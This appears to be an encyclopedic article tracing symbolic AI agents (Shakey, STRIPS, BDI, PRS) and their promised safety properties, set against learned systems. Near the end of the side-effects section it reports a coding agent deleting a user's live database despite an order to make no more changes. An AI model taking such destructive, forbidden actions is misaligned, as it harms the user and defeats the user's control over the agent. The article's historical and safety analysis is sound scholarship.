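# Explicit-Reasoning Agents and Learned Systems: Why Symbolic Architectures Stopped Scaling and What Became of Their Safety Promises

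## What explicit-reasoning agents are and what safety was expected of them

An explicit-reasoning agent is a computer program that decides what to do by consulting stored statements about the state of the world, its goals and its current plan. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have built such agents since the 1960s for uses including robots, spacecraft and simulated aircraft. Because people write the statements in symbols with fixed meanings, many researchers expected these agents to be easier to understand, correct and prove safe than programs that learn their behaviour from data. Trained programs now do most of the work the older designs were meant to do. Which kind performs better is a separate question from how much of the expected safety the older designs delivered and how much of it trained programs can recover.

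### One decision, two programs

Suppose that a delivery robot is taking a parcel to room 12 and meets an obstacle in the north corridor. In one version of the robot, a programmer has supplied three plans, each with a condition for its use:

- North corridor not blocked: go by the north corridor.
- North corridor blocked, south corridor not blocked: go by the south corridor.
- Both corridors blocked: stop and call a person.

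The program also keeps a short list of current data, which includes a goal, Delivered(parcel, room12), and an intention, the plan now under way. When the range sensor detects the obstacle, the program adds a belief, Blocked(north). The current plan's condition no longer holds, so the program switches to the second plan, and the robot turns round and goes south.

The other version runs on a trained network, a large set of numerical weights that converts, say, 360 distance readings and a room number into two wheel speeds. Its makers adjusted the weights over many practice runs until deliveries succeeded. This robot also turns around and goes south.

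An engineer can find out why the first robot turned by reading its list. She can also print every weight and intermediate value in the network, but none of those numbers is labelled "north corridor blocked". The network may have responded to something that merely accompanied blockages during training, such as the outline of a cleaning trolley.

Now suppose someone has cleared the obstacle, so the belief is out of date. In the first program, the engineer deletes one line and the north route becomes available again. To make a comparable change to the network, she would normally collect new runs, train it again and then test whether other behaviour has shifted. The test matters because old knowledge in network-based designs may deteriorate as they learn new behaviour, as *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) points out.

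The first program is also easier to prove things about. Two corridors allow four combinations of belief, and checking the three plans against each combination shows that the program never selects a route that it lists as blocked. That proof is complete, but it covers only the list, so a glass door that the sensor misses will still stop the robot. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* notes similarly that the formula Open(valve221) can be in an agent's database while valve 221 is shut. Proofs about the network are possible in principle, since it is a fixed function from numbers to numbers, but somebody would first have to specify which of the countless patterns of 360 readings count as a blocked corridor.

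### Symbolic and learned systems

The belief, the goal and the intention in the first robot are *explicit mental states*, which are separate data items that the agent's program reads and acts on. The word "mental" is a convention of the field and implies nothing about experience. Separateness matters because it makes knowledge easier to reuse. An ordinary payroll program contains a lot of tax law, but its programmers have mixed that law into the steps for printing payslips. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observe in *Expert Systems* that using the same knowledge to give tax advice would mean recoding the program. A program that held the tax rules as separate items could apply them to a new question, such as how much two more deductions would save.

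A *symbolic architecture* is an agent design in which decisions come from rules or logical inference over explicit mental states. Wooldridge sets out the purest form. The agent's state is a database Δ of logical formulae, and the programmer supplies a set of deduction rules ρ. For each available action *a*, the program tries to establish

Δ ⊢ρ Do(*a*),

which means that the formula "do *a*" follows from the database by the rules. It performs the first action for which it finds a proof. If it finds none, it looks for an action that the rules at least do not forbid, and failing that it does nothing. Wooldridge's example is a cleaning robot on a grid of nine squares, whose most important rule is In(*x*, *y*) ∧ Dirt(*x*, *y*) → Do(suck): if the robot is on a square and there is dirt on that square, suck. The corridor robot is a miniature of a more practical design, the *BDI agent*, which a programmer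 writes in terms of beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans to which the agent has committed). In place of open-ended proof, a BDI agent selects from a *plan library*, the set of ready-made plans that its programmer gives it.

A *learned system* is one whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters set by training. Explicit-reasoning agents and learned systems differ by degree. Kotseruba and Tsotsos reviewed 84 cognitive architectures, which are general designs for a mind-like program, and found that mixtures were the most common type and formed "a continuum" between symbolic designs and networks. Earlier surveys had classified even Soar and ACT-R, two of the best-known architectures, in different ways.

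Some systems also fall outside both definitions. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots whose hand-written rules led straight from sensor readings to actions. The robots stored no model of the world, so they had no beliefs to read even though people had written their behaviour. A decision tree is the reverse case, because training produces it but anyone can follow its branches.

### Who expected safety from legible agents

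Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues (2020), in *Agent programming in the cognitive era*, hope that BDI languages will offer "greater intelligibility and verifiability compared to agents where programs are learned". On intelligibility, they argue that people make sense of one another by asking what someone intends. A user can likewise ask an agent that stores its commitments which goal it is working towards and why it chose one route over another, and can get some idea of what it will do next. On verifiability, they argue that a program written in terms of beliefs and plans is abstract enough for formal proofs about its decisions, whereas learned policies are often opaque and come without formal guarantees. This was a 2020 judgement from within the BDI tradition, made in a viewpoint article that cites other studies but makes no comparison of its own.

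The same article acknowledges that BDI platforms choose among plans a developer has written. They have some support for trying another plan when one fails, but they don't help generate new plans while the agent runs. The predictability that Bordini and colleagues praise comes largely from this limitation, since users can foresee what an agent will do when its plans were written in advance.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, contains a broader version of the hope. They imagine a bank whose mortgage algorithm approves fewer and fewer black applicants although it never receives an applicant's race. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network (a graph of probabilities linking named variables), an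 auditor may discover that it relies on addresses in poor districts. They conclude that algorithms should be "transparent to inspection" as well as powerful. Both of their readable examples are products of machine learning, so the chapter supports readable systems in general, not hand-written ones in particular.

The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves and could only be confident that they would tend towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that for an agent that works across many unforeseen situations, checking its behaviour in every one is hopeless, and "we must verify what the system is trying to do". An agent with its goal written in a known place seems ideal for such a check.

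### Five properties that can come apart

Words such as "transparent" and "intelligible" cover several properties a person might want in an agent. An agent can have one and lack another, so each property needs its own name.

*Inspectability* means that a person can read what the agent believes and is trying to do. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called for this in 1977, writing that programs should be "intelligible and explicit" if humans were to keep control. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a survey post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes her along with Galliers, who argued in 1988 that a theory written as logical axioms is "open to examination". But the post also questions whether this advantage holds for large systems. Two hundred rules may well be clearer than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes. With 100,000 of each, the comparison is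 much less certain, because a person can at least query the network for its estimate on a given topic. A large body of rules may offer no such summary, so people can be able to read every rule without understanding the whole system.

A *faithful explanation* names the factors that actually produced the decision. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects to building a second model to explain an opaque one, because the resulting explanations are often unreliable. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is "faithful to what the model actually computes". An engineer could easily attach a program to the corridor network that prints "turned because the north corridor was blocked", and the sentence would usually sound right regardless of what the network had responded to. Symbolic agents can have a milder form of this problem.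 Bordini and colleagues note that developers often have to write their own code for choosing among several applicable plans. If two southern routes are open and this code picks one to save battery, a report that lists only beliefs and plans will omit the deciding factor, so the explanation will not be faithful even though the agent is inspectable.

*Correctability* means that a person can change a belief, goal or rule and get the intended change in behaviour. It is the oldest of these hopes. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy proposed an "advice taker", a program that would deduce its actions from sentences in a formal language. He expected that people could improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", with little or no knowledge of the program's internals.

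XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computer systems, was readable but fell far short of this. Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, that about half of them changed every year, and that it was increasingly hard to change, although it still performed satisfactorily. The company was developing a new rule language, largely to make maintenance easier. Anyone who knew the notation could read an XCON rule, but changing one safely required knowing how it would interact with thousands of others.

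An agent has *enforceable constraints* if a stated prohibition blocks every action that would break it, whatever goal the agent is pursuing. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, show why a readable goal is not enough. Their example is a software agent that receives an order to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. The goal is in plain view and perfectly innocent; the harm is in the means. Their remedy is a constraint called dont-disturb(*C*), where *C* is a logical sentence such as "every file is either on backup tape or still on disk". Let *W*₀ describe the world at the start and *W*ⱼ the world after the *j*-th action of a plan. The plan satisfies the constraint if, for every step *j* and every way θ of filling in the variables of *C*,

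if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ.

Every instance of *C* that was true at the start must stay true throughout. The agent need not repair violations it finds on arrival, so no two constraints of this kind can contradict each other. Before adding an action to a plan, the planner tests the action's effects against every constraint. If it detects a threat, it can sometimes disarm it, for instance by copying the file to tape. Otherwise it must reject the action, even if that means not carrying out a direct order.

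Weld and Etzioni's guarantee depends on the assumptions that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly its predicted effects. Enforcement also does not require legible beliefs, since a mechanical governor that caps wheel speed would work as surely on the corridor network as on the rule-based robot.

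*Verifiability*, finally, means that a stated requirement can be proved to hold in every case that a model of the system allows. One way to prove this is model checking, an automatic search through all the states the model can reach. The four-case check of the corridor robot was a proof of this kind done by hand. Larger checks are harder because each additional yes-or-no belief doubles the number of cases, so twenty beliefs give more than a million. MIRI quotes a 1993 warning by the computer scientist John Fox that a proof is only as sound as the specifier's ability to anticipate the hazards that will arise in use. An agent can therefore be dangerous even when the proof has no errors, because the specifier may have missed a hazard.

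An agent can also be verifiable without being readable while it runs. Wooldridge describes work by Leslie Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein, who specified agents in logic and then compiled the specification into a very simple equivalent machine. A person can reason about the specification, but the machine that acts on it contains no list of beliefs to read.

### Three meanings of "scale"

The usual verdict on symbolic architectures is that they did not scale, and that verdict runs together three kinds of growth.

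One is *breadth of knowledge*, the range of situations an agent can handle. The corridor robot has no plan for a wet floor or a fire drill. XCON used thousands of rules for one task at one company.

Another is *computation per decision*. An agent that derives each action by logical proof may finish after the world has changed, when that action may no longer be the best one. Wooldridge adds that with full first-order logic the search for a proof may never end. Brooks's direct rules avoid this problem. In Wooldridge's simplified version, the time to choose an action grows at worst with the square of the number of rules or of possible sensor inputs, whichever is larger, and designers can build the choice into hardware so that it takes constant time. A simple trained network also performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each decision, however hard that decision would be to derive by logic.

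The remaining kind is *human labour per unit of ability*. If half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed in a year, its maintainers were revising about 3,100 rules, or roughly a dozen every working day, mostly to keep an existing ability up to date. Wright (1993), looking back on the same program under its earlier name, R1, called its maintenance "an expensive process". The labour of writing down, item by item, what a system must know is called the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. Faster computers shorten a proof search but do not reduce the work of writing rules. Training replaces much of that work with data and computation, but it usually gives up the labelled items that people relied on to inspect and correct the system.

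Researchers tried these ideas in very different systems. The robot Shakey (1966–1972) planned its movements from a logical description of its rooms. Work on Cyc, a hand-written store of common knowledge, began in 1984, and the first BDI systems date from the same decade. In the 1990s, researchers built the rule-based pilots of TacAir-Soar, the explanation program Debrief, and Remote Agent, which controlled a NASA spacecraft in 1999. In the 2020s, researchers asked the same questions about language models that write out plans in ordinary words, a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and hybrid agents that place learned components under explicit rules.

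## Shakey and STRIPS: planning from a world described in logic

Between 1966 and 1972, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned its movements by reasoning over sentences of logic. An experimenter at a teletype could read and change the sentences that the robot's program currently treated as true. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's reports on the second, more capable version, which SRI completed in 1971. The reports state openly how much the system depended on carefully prepared rooms.

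### From camera to wheels

Shakey was a platform three feet long and two feet wide. It carried a television camera, an optical range finder and several "catwhiskers", wires that signalled contact with an obstacle. A large computer controlled it by radio. The central part of the software was a model of the world, written as sentences in the predicate calculus, a notation for stating that things have properties and stand in relations. INROOM(BOX1, RCLK), for instance, meant that box 1 was in the room with the clock on the wall. For the experiments that SRI later filmed, the model began with 170 sentences about seven rooms, eight doorways, three boxes and the robot. This was a large model by the standards of earlier problem-solving programs.

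Shakey turned a picture into a logical sentence through a series of special-purpose steps. Given a box's rough position from the model, a routine named LOBLOC pointed the camera there and took a coarse picture. It used the model to calculate where the wall should meet the floor and erased everything above that line, including skirting boards and door frames. It grouped what remained into patches of similar brightness, picked the patch most like a floor (large, bright and low in the picture) and looked for the faces of the box among the neighbouring patches. The bottom edges of those faces showed where the corners of the box touched the floor. The routine then used geometry to convert the corners into floor coordinates and added a sentence of the form AT(BOX1, *x*, *y*) to the model.

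LOBLOC needed the robot's own position to within about a foot, so vision and the model depended on each other. To handle drift, SRI added a sentence to the model that recorded the estimated error in the robot's position, and the program raised this estimate after every movement. Once the estimate passed a set tolerance, the camera took a picture of a landmark such as a door jamb, and the program corrected the position and reset the error.

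Layers of hand-written routines controlled the robot's movement. The lowest-level routine for pushing a box was a list of tests. It checked whether the box was close enough to its target, whether the program's estimate of the box's position was accurate enough to continue, and whether the box had passed the target or hit a wall. If none of these tests ended the push and the robot had proper contact with the box, the robot rolled forward and the routine started the tests again from the top. To prevent endless repetition, the routine stopped before executing any line a fourth time and returned control to the routine above it.

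Experimenters could use the same model to inspect and correct Shakey's facts about the world. The command FETCH, followed by a pattern such as INROOM($, R1), listed everything in room R1. DELETE and REPLACE changed the model's sentences, and the next plan started from the changed sentences.

### A plan worked by hand

The planner was STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. A user states a goal as a logical sentence, and the program looks for a sequence of actions leading to a model in which a theorem prover can prove that sentence. As Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, explain, each action has a precondition, a list of sentences to delete from the model and a list of sentences to add. Nilsson's report gives two simple actions:

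| Action | Precondition | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU(*d*, *r*, *r′*): go through door *d* from room *r* to room *r′* | INROOM(ROBOT, *r*) and CONNECTS(*d*, *r*, *r′*) | the robot's old room | INROOM(ROBOT, *r′*) |
| PUSHTHRU(*b*, *d*, *r*, *r′*): push object *b* through door *d* from room *r* to room *r′* | INROOM(*b*, *r*), INROOM(ROBOT, *r*) and CONNECTS(*d*, *r*, *r′*) | the old rooms of the robot and *b* | INROOM(ROBOT, *r′*) and INROOM(*b*, *r′*) |

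Let the robot be in room R1 and BOX1 in room R2. Door D1 joins R1 and R2, and door D2 joins R2 and a third room, R3. The goal is to have some box in R1:

∃*x* (BOX(*x*) ∧ INROOM(*x*, R1)).

STRIPS works backwards from what is missing:

1. The theorem prover cannot prove the goal from the initial model. It could if the model contained INROOM(BOX1, R1).
2. PUSHTHRU can add that sentence, with BOX1 as the object and R1 as the destination. Its precondition becomes a new subgoal.
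3. With R2 as the starting room and D1 as the door, only INROOM(ROBOT, R2) is missing.
4. GOTHRU can add INROOM(ROBOT, R2), and its own precondition already holds, because the robot is in R1 and D1 leads to R2.
5. STRIPS applies GOTHRU to the model, replacing INROOM(ROBOT, R1) with INROOM(ROBOT, R2). The precondition of the push now holds. Applying the push puts the robot and the box in R1, and the prover can prove the goal.

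The finished plan is GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2), followed by PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1). The robot has not moved yet, because STRIPS has only edited hypothetical versions of the model.

A separate program called PLANEX carried out the plans. It used a triangular table that recorded which sentences each step needed and whether an earlier step or the initial state had supplied them. After every action, PLANEX looked for the step nearest the goal from which the rest of the plan could still succeed. It could therefore repeat a step that had failed or skip one that had become unnecessary by chance. The table also amounts to a faithful explanation of the plan. For example, it shows that the robot went to R2 first because the push needed INROOM(ROBOT, R2), which GOTHRU supplied.

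In one filmed experiment, Shakey received a typed English order to block a particular doorway with box 2. STRIPS planned a route through a "mystery room", whose contents the model listed as unknown, and the experimenters put an extra box in front of the exit the robot was going to use. The camera detected the obstruction, and a vision routine worked out its size and position, named it BOX3 and recorded in the model that it blocked the door. PLANEX then found that the same general plan would work with a different pair of doors, and Shakey went round and finished the job. STRIPS reused part of the stored plan for a second task, moving BOX3 out of the way.

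A film shows that a system can do something, but not how often. Moravec (1998) writes in *Shakey the robot* that "on a very good day" the robot could make and carry out such plans over several hours.

### The frame problem

Pushing a box changes its position but not the colour of the walls, the positions of the other boxes or which rooms the doors connect. People take this for granted, but a program that reasons purely by logical deduction can conclude that the walls are still white only if the sentences it has been given imply it. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first posed this problem in 1969. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy describes it as the problem of how to avoid stating everything that an action does not change.

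Nilsson and Fikes had seen this problem left unsolved in an earlier planner by Cordell Green, which expressed the whole planning problem as a single theorem. Every sentence included a term for the state of the world it described. The programmer had to write an axiom stating that when the robot goes from one place to another, every object stays where it was, and similar axioms for other actions and other kinds of fact. SRI described eight actions to STRIPS for the filmed experiments. With eight actions and twenty kinds of fact, there could be up to 160 combinations, and most would need an axiom stating that the action leaves that kind of fact unchanged. The theorem prover also had to use these axioms, so showing that a box was still in place after ten moves could take ten separate deductions.

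STRIPS avoids all this with the convention that whatever an action's description does not mention stays the same. In the worked example, CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3) stayed in the model through both actions without any proof that it still held. Nilsson and Fikes updated the model entirely outside the logic and used the theorem prover only to answer questions about one model at a time.

However, the program's model of the world is only as accurate as its delete lists. If an action makes a sentence false and the action's author forgot to list that sentence, it stays in the model and nothing distinguishes it from a true one. Sentences derived from other sentences are especially prone to this. For example, the program may have derived from two positions that box 1 is next to box 2, which stops being true when the robot pushes box 1 away. SRI addressed this by storing with each derived sentence the basic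 sentences it depended on, and discarding the derived sentence when any of those was removed.

Nilsson's report describes a subtler mistake. STRIPS could store a general plan for pushing one object to one place and a second object to another. If it later used the same object for both, the plan's predicted result put that object in two places at once. Each logical sentence was readable, but the error came from how the sentences combined. The researchers fixed the error by adding a condition that the two objects be different.

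Philosophers have since used the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how any thinker can tell which of its beliefs a new event affects without checking them all. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* separates this question from the technical one. STRIPS does not answer the wider question, because its programmers decided what was relevant when they wrote the lists.

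### How large the search can become

Even with correct lists, the planner still has to find a plan. A model with *n* independent true-or-false facts allows 2ⁿ states, so thirty facts allow about a billion. On Shakey's map, the robot and three boxes can be distributed among seven rooms in 7⁴ = 2,401 ways. Ten more boxes would add only about seventy sentences to the model but would raise the number of arrangements to 7¹⁴, or roughly 678 billion.

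STRIPS works back from the goal, so it considers only actions that would supply a missing sentence. In the box-fetching example, this led it straight to the answer. But several actions may look relevant at each point, and a bad choice may not show until much later. Four options at each of twenty steps make about a trillion sequences. Each step also involves proofs, and a proof attempt in first-order logic may never end. STRIPS therefore sets a fixed limit on the prover's effort and treats a sentence as not yet proved if the prover reaches that limit.

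Helmert's lecture notes *AI Planning* (2009) describe the difficulty of planning. The time it takes grows only polynomially (as some fixed power) with the number of states, but that number may be exponentially larger than the length of the task description a person writes. No known algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of the description.

Bylander (1994) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for the simplest form of STRIPS, where every fact is a plain statement such as INROOM(BOX1, R2), with no variables. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others, and most researchers believe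 that no such method exists. According to *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, finding the shortest plan is also PSPACE-complete, as is finding the plan whose actions have the lowest total weight. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) recount in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that Bylander's result holds even when each action has at most two preconditions.

One source of the difficulty is that a short description can require an extremely long plan. For example, a row of fifty switches, all initially off, can work as a binary counter. The rightmost switch can be turned on whenever it is off. Any other switch can be turned on only when every switch to its right is on, and turning it on turns all of those off. Fifty short action descriptions define the counter completely, but getting all the switches on takes 2⁵⁰ − 1 actions, or about 36 million years at one action per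 second.

Results like Bylander's don't show why symbolic planning failed, though people have often read them that way. A worst-case result means that no fast method solves every problem the notation can express. It doesn't show how common the hard problems are, and fetching boxes from adjacent rooms isn't one of them. Bylander himself identifies restricted kinds of planning that are tractable, and modern planners routinely solve large structured problems. The result also applies to any technique, so a trained network could no more solve every problem quickly and correctly than a symbolic planner could. Learned systems avoid this limit only by sometimes being wrong or by facing easier cases, and symbolic planners can do the same.

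### Brooks's objection

A planner needs true sentences about the world before it can search for a plan. Rodney Brooks, who built robots that had no stored model to plan over, argued that Shakey got those sentences only because SRI had engineered its surroundings. Nilsson's report largely supports him. The boxes and wedges had flat faces in plain red, grey or white. Black had given better contrast, but it reflected too little light back to the range finder. Pale walls and evenly spaced ceiling lights nearly eliminated shadows, and SRI chose floor tiles without detectable markings. Even so, the routine that checked whether a path was clear raised false alarms when it was first run, because it picked up the texture of the tiles at steep camera angles.

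In some cases the program gave its model priority over its sensors. The model marked the contents of every room except the mystery room as known. If Shakey bumped into something in a known room, the program assumed its estimate of the robot's position was wrong and looked for a landmark to correct it, instead of recording a new object. That was sensible in rooms where nothing appeared unexpectedly, but it would often be the wrong conclusion in an office where people leave bags and chairs about.

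*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) proposed building robots from parallel "activity producers", each connected directly to sensing and movement, instead of modules that pass descriptions to one another. In one of Brooks's early designs, the bottom layer kept the robot from touching things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places its sensors picked out. The lower layers kept working whatever the upper ones did. The robot had no record of the corridor to update when a chair appeared there. Its sensors registered the chair and the bottom layer steered away. Brooks reported that his robots operated unsupervised in ordinary offices, which Shakey never did.

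They could not have taken Shakey's orders, though. "Block that doorway with box 2" refers to a particular door and a particular box, which may both be out of sight, so a robot has to store something about them to comply. Brooks acknowledged that twenty years after Shakey, no mobile robot had matched everything it did in a more general setting. He argued against explicitly stored goals and a single objective model in which every entity has its own entry, but not against all representation. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a passage in which he complained of being read as rejecting every kind.

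For safety, losing the stored goal matters more than losing the map. A bottom layer that always avoids collisions is an enforceable constraint, and arguably a sturdier one than anything in Shakey, because it does not depend on a correct model. But a layered robot has no stored goal that an engineer could read to learn what it is trying to do, and adding a prohibition requires new wiring or code.

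### A First Law for planners

Weld and Etzioni made much the same complaint about reactive agents in their 1994 proposal for constraining a planner, which takes its name from Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics. They pointed out that an engineer would have to arrange such an agent's reactions separately for each goal, and again for each user with a different idea of harm. They wanted a user to be able to state a prohibition once, as a sentence, and have it apply to every goal.

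They also chose a setting where sensing was easier. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) had replied to Brooks that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them are inexpensive. A software agent can list a directory without inferring its contents from a camera image.

Their stronger constraint is dont-disturb(*C*), which holds throughout a plan and takes priority over the order. The weaker one, restore(*C*), covers things that an agent may disturb as long as it tidies up. An agent under restore(compressed(*f*)) may unpack old mail files in order to search them, but must pack them again. In the notation used for dont-disturb, where *W*₀ is the world at the start and θ is a way of filling in the variables, let *W*ₙ be the world after the last action and *G* the goal. A plan satisfies restore(*C*) if, for every θ,

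if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ.

The last clause lets the goal win. If the user's order logically requires a file to end up unpacked, the agent leaves it unpacked.

To enforce dont-disturb, the planner runs a test each time it considers adding an action. A function called violation takes one effect of the action and one constraint, and returns the condition under which the effect would make the constraint false. If the constraint protects "*P* or *Q*" and the action makes *P* false, the constraint is violated only if *Q* is false too, so the function returns ¬*Q*. The test is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects times the length of the constraint.

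The order to bring disk use below 90% shows the test at work. In the planner's notation, the constraint that every file be on tape or on disk is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file)).

The planner considers the command rm paper.tex, which deletes a document. The effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), and violation returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex). Deleting the document is therefore harmful if it is not on tape. The planner has four possible responses:

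| Response | When it is available | For rm paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start, so the action makes nothing worse | No: the file exists |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, which the planner can make false beforehand | No: rm deletes unconditionally |
| Evade | The planner can make sure that the harmful condition is false once the action is complete | Yes: copy the file to tape first |
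| Refuse | Always | Yes: drop the action and look for another way |

If the planner evades, it makes "paper.tex is on tape" a new subgoal, and ordinary planning adds a step to archive the file before deleting it. If there is no tape drive, the planner refuses to delete the file and searches for something else to delete. If nothing else will do, the agent does not carry out the order. Safety needs no separate module here, because the planner handles a threat to a constraint much as it handles a step that would undo another step in the plan.

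The planner handles restore constraints in two passes. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, then goes through the plan's actions and adds a clean-up goal for each protected condition they disturb, abandoning any clean-up goal it cannot achieve. Weld and Etzioni admit that the first pass may choose an action whose side effects cannot be undone, even when a cleaner action would have worked just as well. They did not encounter this problem in the cases they examined, where most actions were easy to reverse.

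How well the constraint protects the document depends on its wording. An agent can free disk space without deleting paper.tex by overwriting it with an empty file of the same name. The sentence isa(paper.tex, file) remains true, so the test finds no violation, but the document's contents are lost. A programmer has to foresee each such case to guard against it. Forbidding any change to a file's contents would prevent this one, but it would also rule out compressing files, which is probably what the user hoped the agent would do.

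The other weakness comes from STRIPS. Suppose the user archived the document in March and has since rewritten half of it. Unless the description of the editing action removes the sentence written.to.tape(paper.tex), that sentence stays in the model, and the planner will conclude that deleting the file is harmless. Weld and Etzioni require each action description to list every change the action makes, so their guarantee relies on the frame convention and carries the same dangers. They also assume that only the agent changes anything, which rules out a user who edits her own files. They say the most important open question is how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

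Some harms fit neither constraint. An agent may have to use up resources to do its job, and minimizing consumption could mean comparing every possible plan. The second half of Asimov's law, preventing people from harming themselves, raises worse problems. Weld and Etzioni suspected that users would find an agent that tried to do this extremely annoying, and that it might neglect its work to watch for dangers.

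### Side effects in learned agents

Researchers returned to the problem in the 2010s for agents that learn from rewards. Such an agent has no list of action effects to test and often no named conditions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to move a box across a room and its reward doesn't depend on the vase.

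The main line of work tries to penalise disturbance in general, so that nobody has to list what is fragile. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) measure how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the agent then maximises

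*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

where *R* is the reward for the task and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Breaking a vase closes off whatever the agent could have done with it, so it costs something even if no one thought of vases. In a follow-up the same year, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough for agents to avoid many side effects in large grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life.

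This removes the need to name each condition but loses the guarantee, because a large enough reward outweighs the penalty, whereas no user's order outweighs a dont-disturb constraint. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) brings back a strict order of priority. It ranks several safety terms, including a version of the Turner penalty, above the task reward, much as dont-disturb ranks above the user's goal. Its proofs hold only under stated assumptions about the agent and its environment.

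Impact penalties have had little visible influence on the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026. Developers of these agents mostly rely on restricted permissions, requests for confirmation and, in some systems, programs that check each proposed action against written rules. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes. His instruction was part of the model's input text, and nothing checked the agent's commands against it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of test and live databases.

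## Belief-desire-intention agents: goals and commitments as data

A planner such as STRIPS works out a whole plan before the robot moves, and the world may change while it plans. People also have limited time to deliberate. In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman described how they cope by forming intentions, which are commitments to a course of action that they normally keep until something significant changes. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store such commitments as data, separately from their beliefs and goals.

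### Why an agent with little time needs intentions

Suppose a woman decides on Monday to take the 8:15 train to a meeting on Friday. She now has to work out how to reach the station in time. The decision also rules out conflicting plans, so if a colleague suggests breakfast at eight on Friday, she can decline without weighing the breakfast against the meeting. On the day, she keeps track of whether the plan is working and looks for another train if she misses hers.

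*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) presents a logic that captures the three roles Bratman gave intentions. The logic also separates what an agent intends from what it only expects. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may expect pain, but she won't try to cause it if the injection works. Likewise, a BDI agent isn't committed to causing the side effects of its plans or to avoiding them, which is why Weld and Etzioni needed separate constraints.

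*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) used air-traffic control to make the case for intentions to engineers. A system may have to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while the wind shifts. Under decision theory, the system would choose again after every change, but the calculation takes time, and the wind may shift again before it ends. An ordinary program would run the chosen procedure to the end even if the wind had made it pointless. A system that stores its current choice as an intention can keep to it and reconsider only when a significant change occurs. This argument rests on the strong assumption that the system can recognise a significant change instantly. Rao and Georgeff's air-traffic system, OASIS, was under test at Sydney airport when they wrote the paper.

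### The Procedural Reasoning System

SRI, which had built Shakey, also developed the first well-known BDI program, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes PRS as having a database of beliefs written in predicate calculus, a set of current goals, a library of procedures and a stack of the procedures now under way. The procedures on the stack are the system's intentions. Each procedure has a condition that states when it is useful and a body made up mostly of subgoals.

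Georgeff and Lansky had two main complaints about earlier planners. These planners built every plan from primitive actions, although people get much of their practical knowledge ready-made, through instruction or training. They also settled the whole plan in advance, although much of the information a plan needs becomes available only during execution. A driver heading for the airport, for example, chooses a lane when she sees the traffic. PRS therefore waits until it reaches each subgoal to choose a procedure for it.

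Georgeff and Lansky tested PRS on a robot called Flakey, which played an astronaut's assistant on a space station. PRS first planned a rough route, such as "go to the end of the corridor, turn right, take the third room on the left". It then filled in the details of each leg as the robot came to it, while other procedures read the sonar, counted doorways and steered round obstacles. When an experimenter typed in a simulated jet failure, PRS interrupted whatever the robot was doing and began to diagnose the fault. Unlike Shakey's software, which could repair a plan for a fixed goal, PRS could put the goal aside for a more urgent one. Georgeff and Lansky report that the robot managed much of the scenario, but they give no count of trials or failures.

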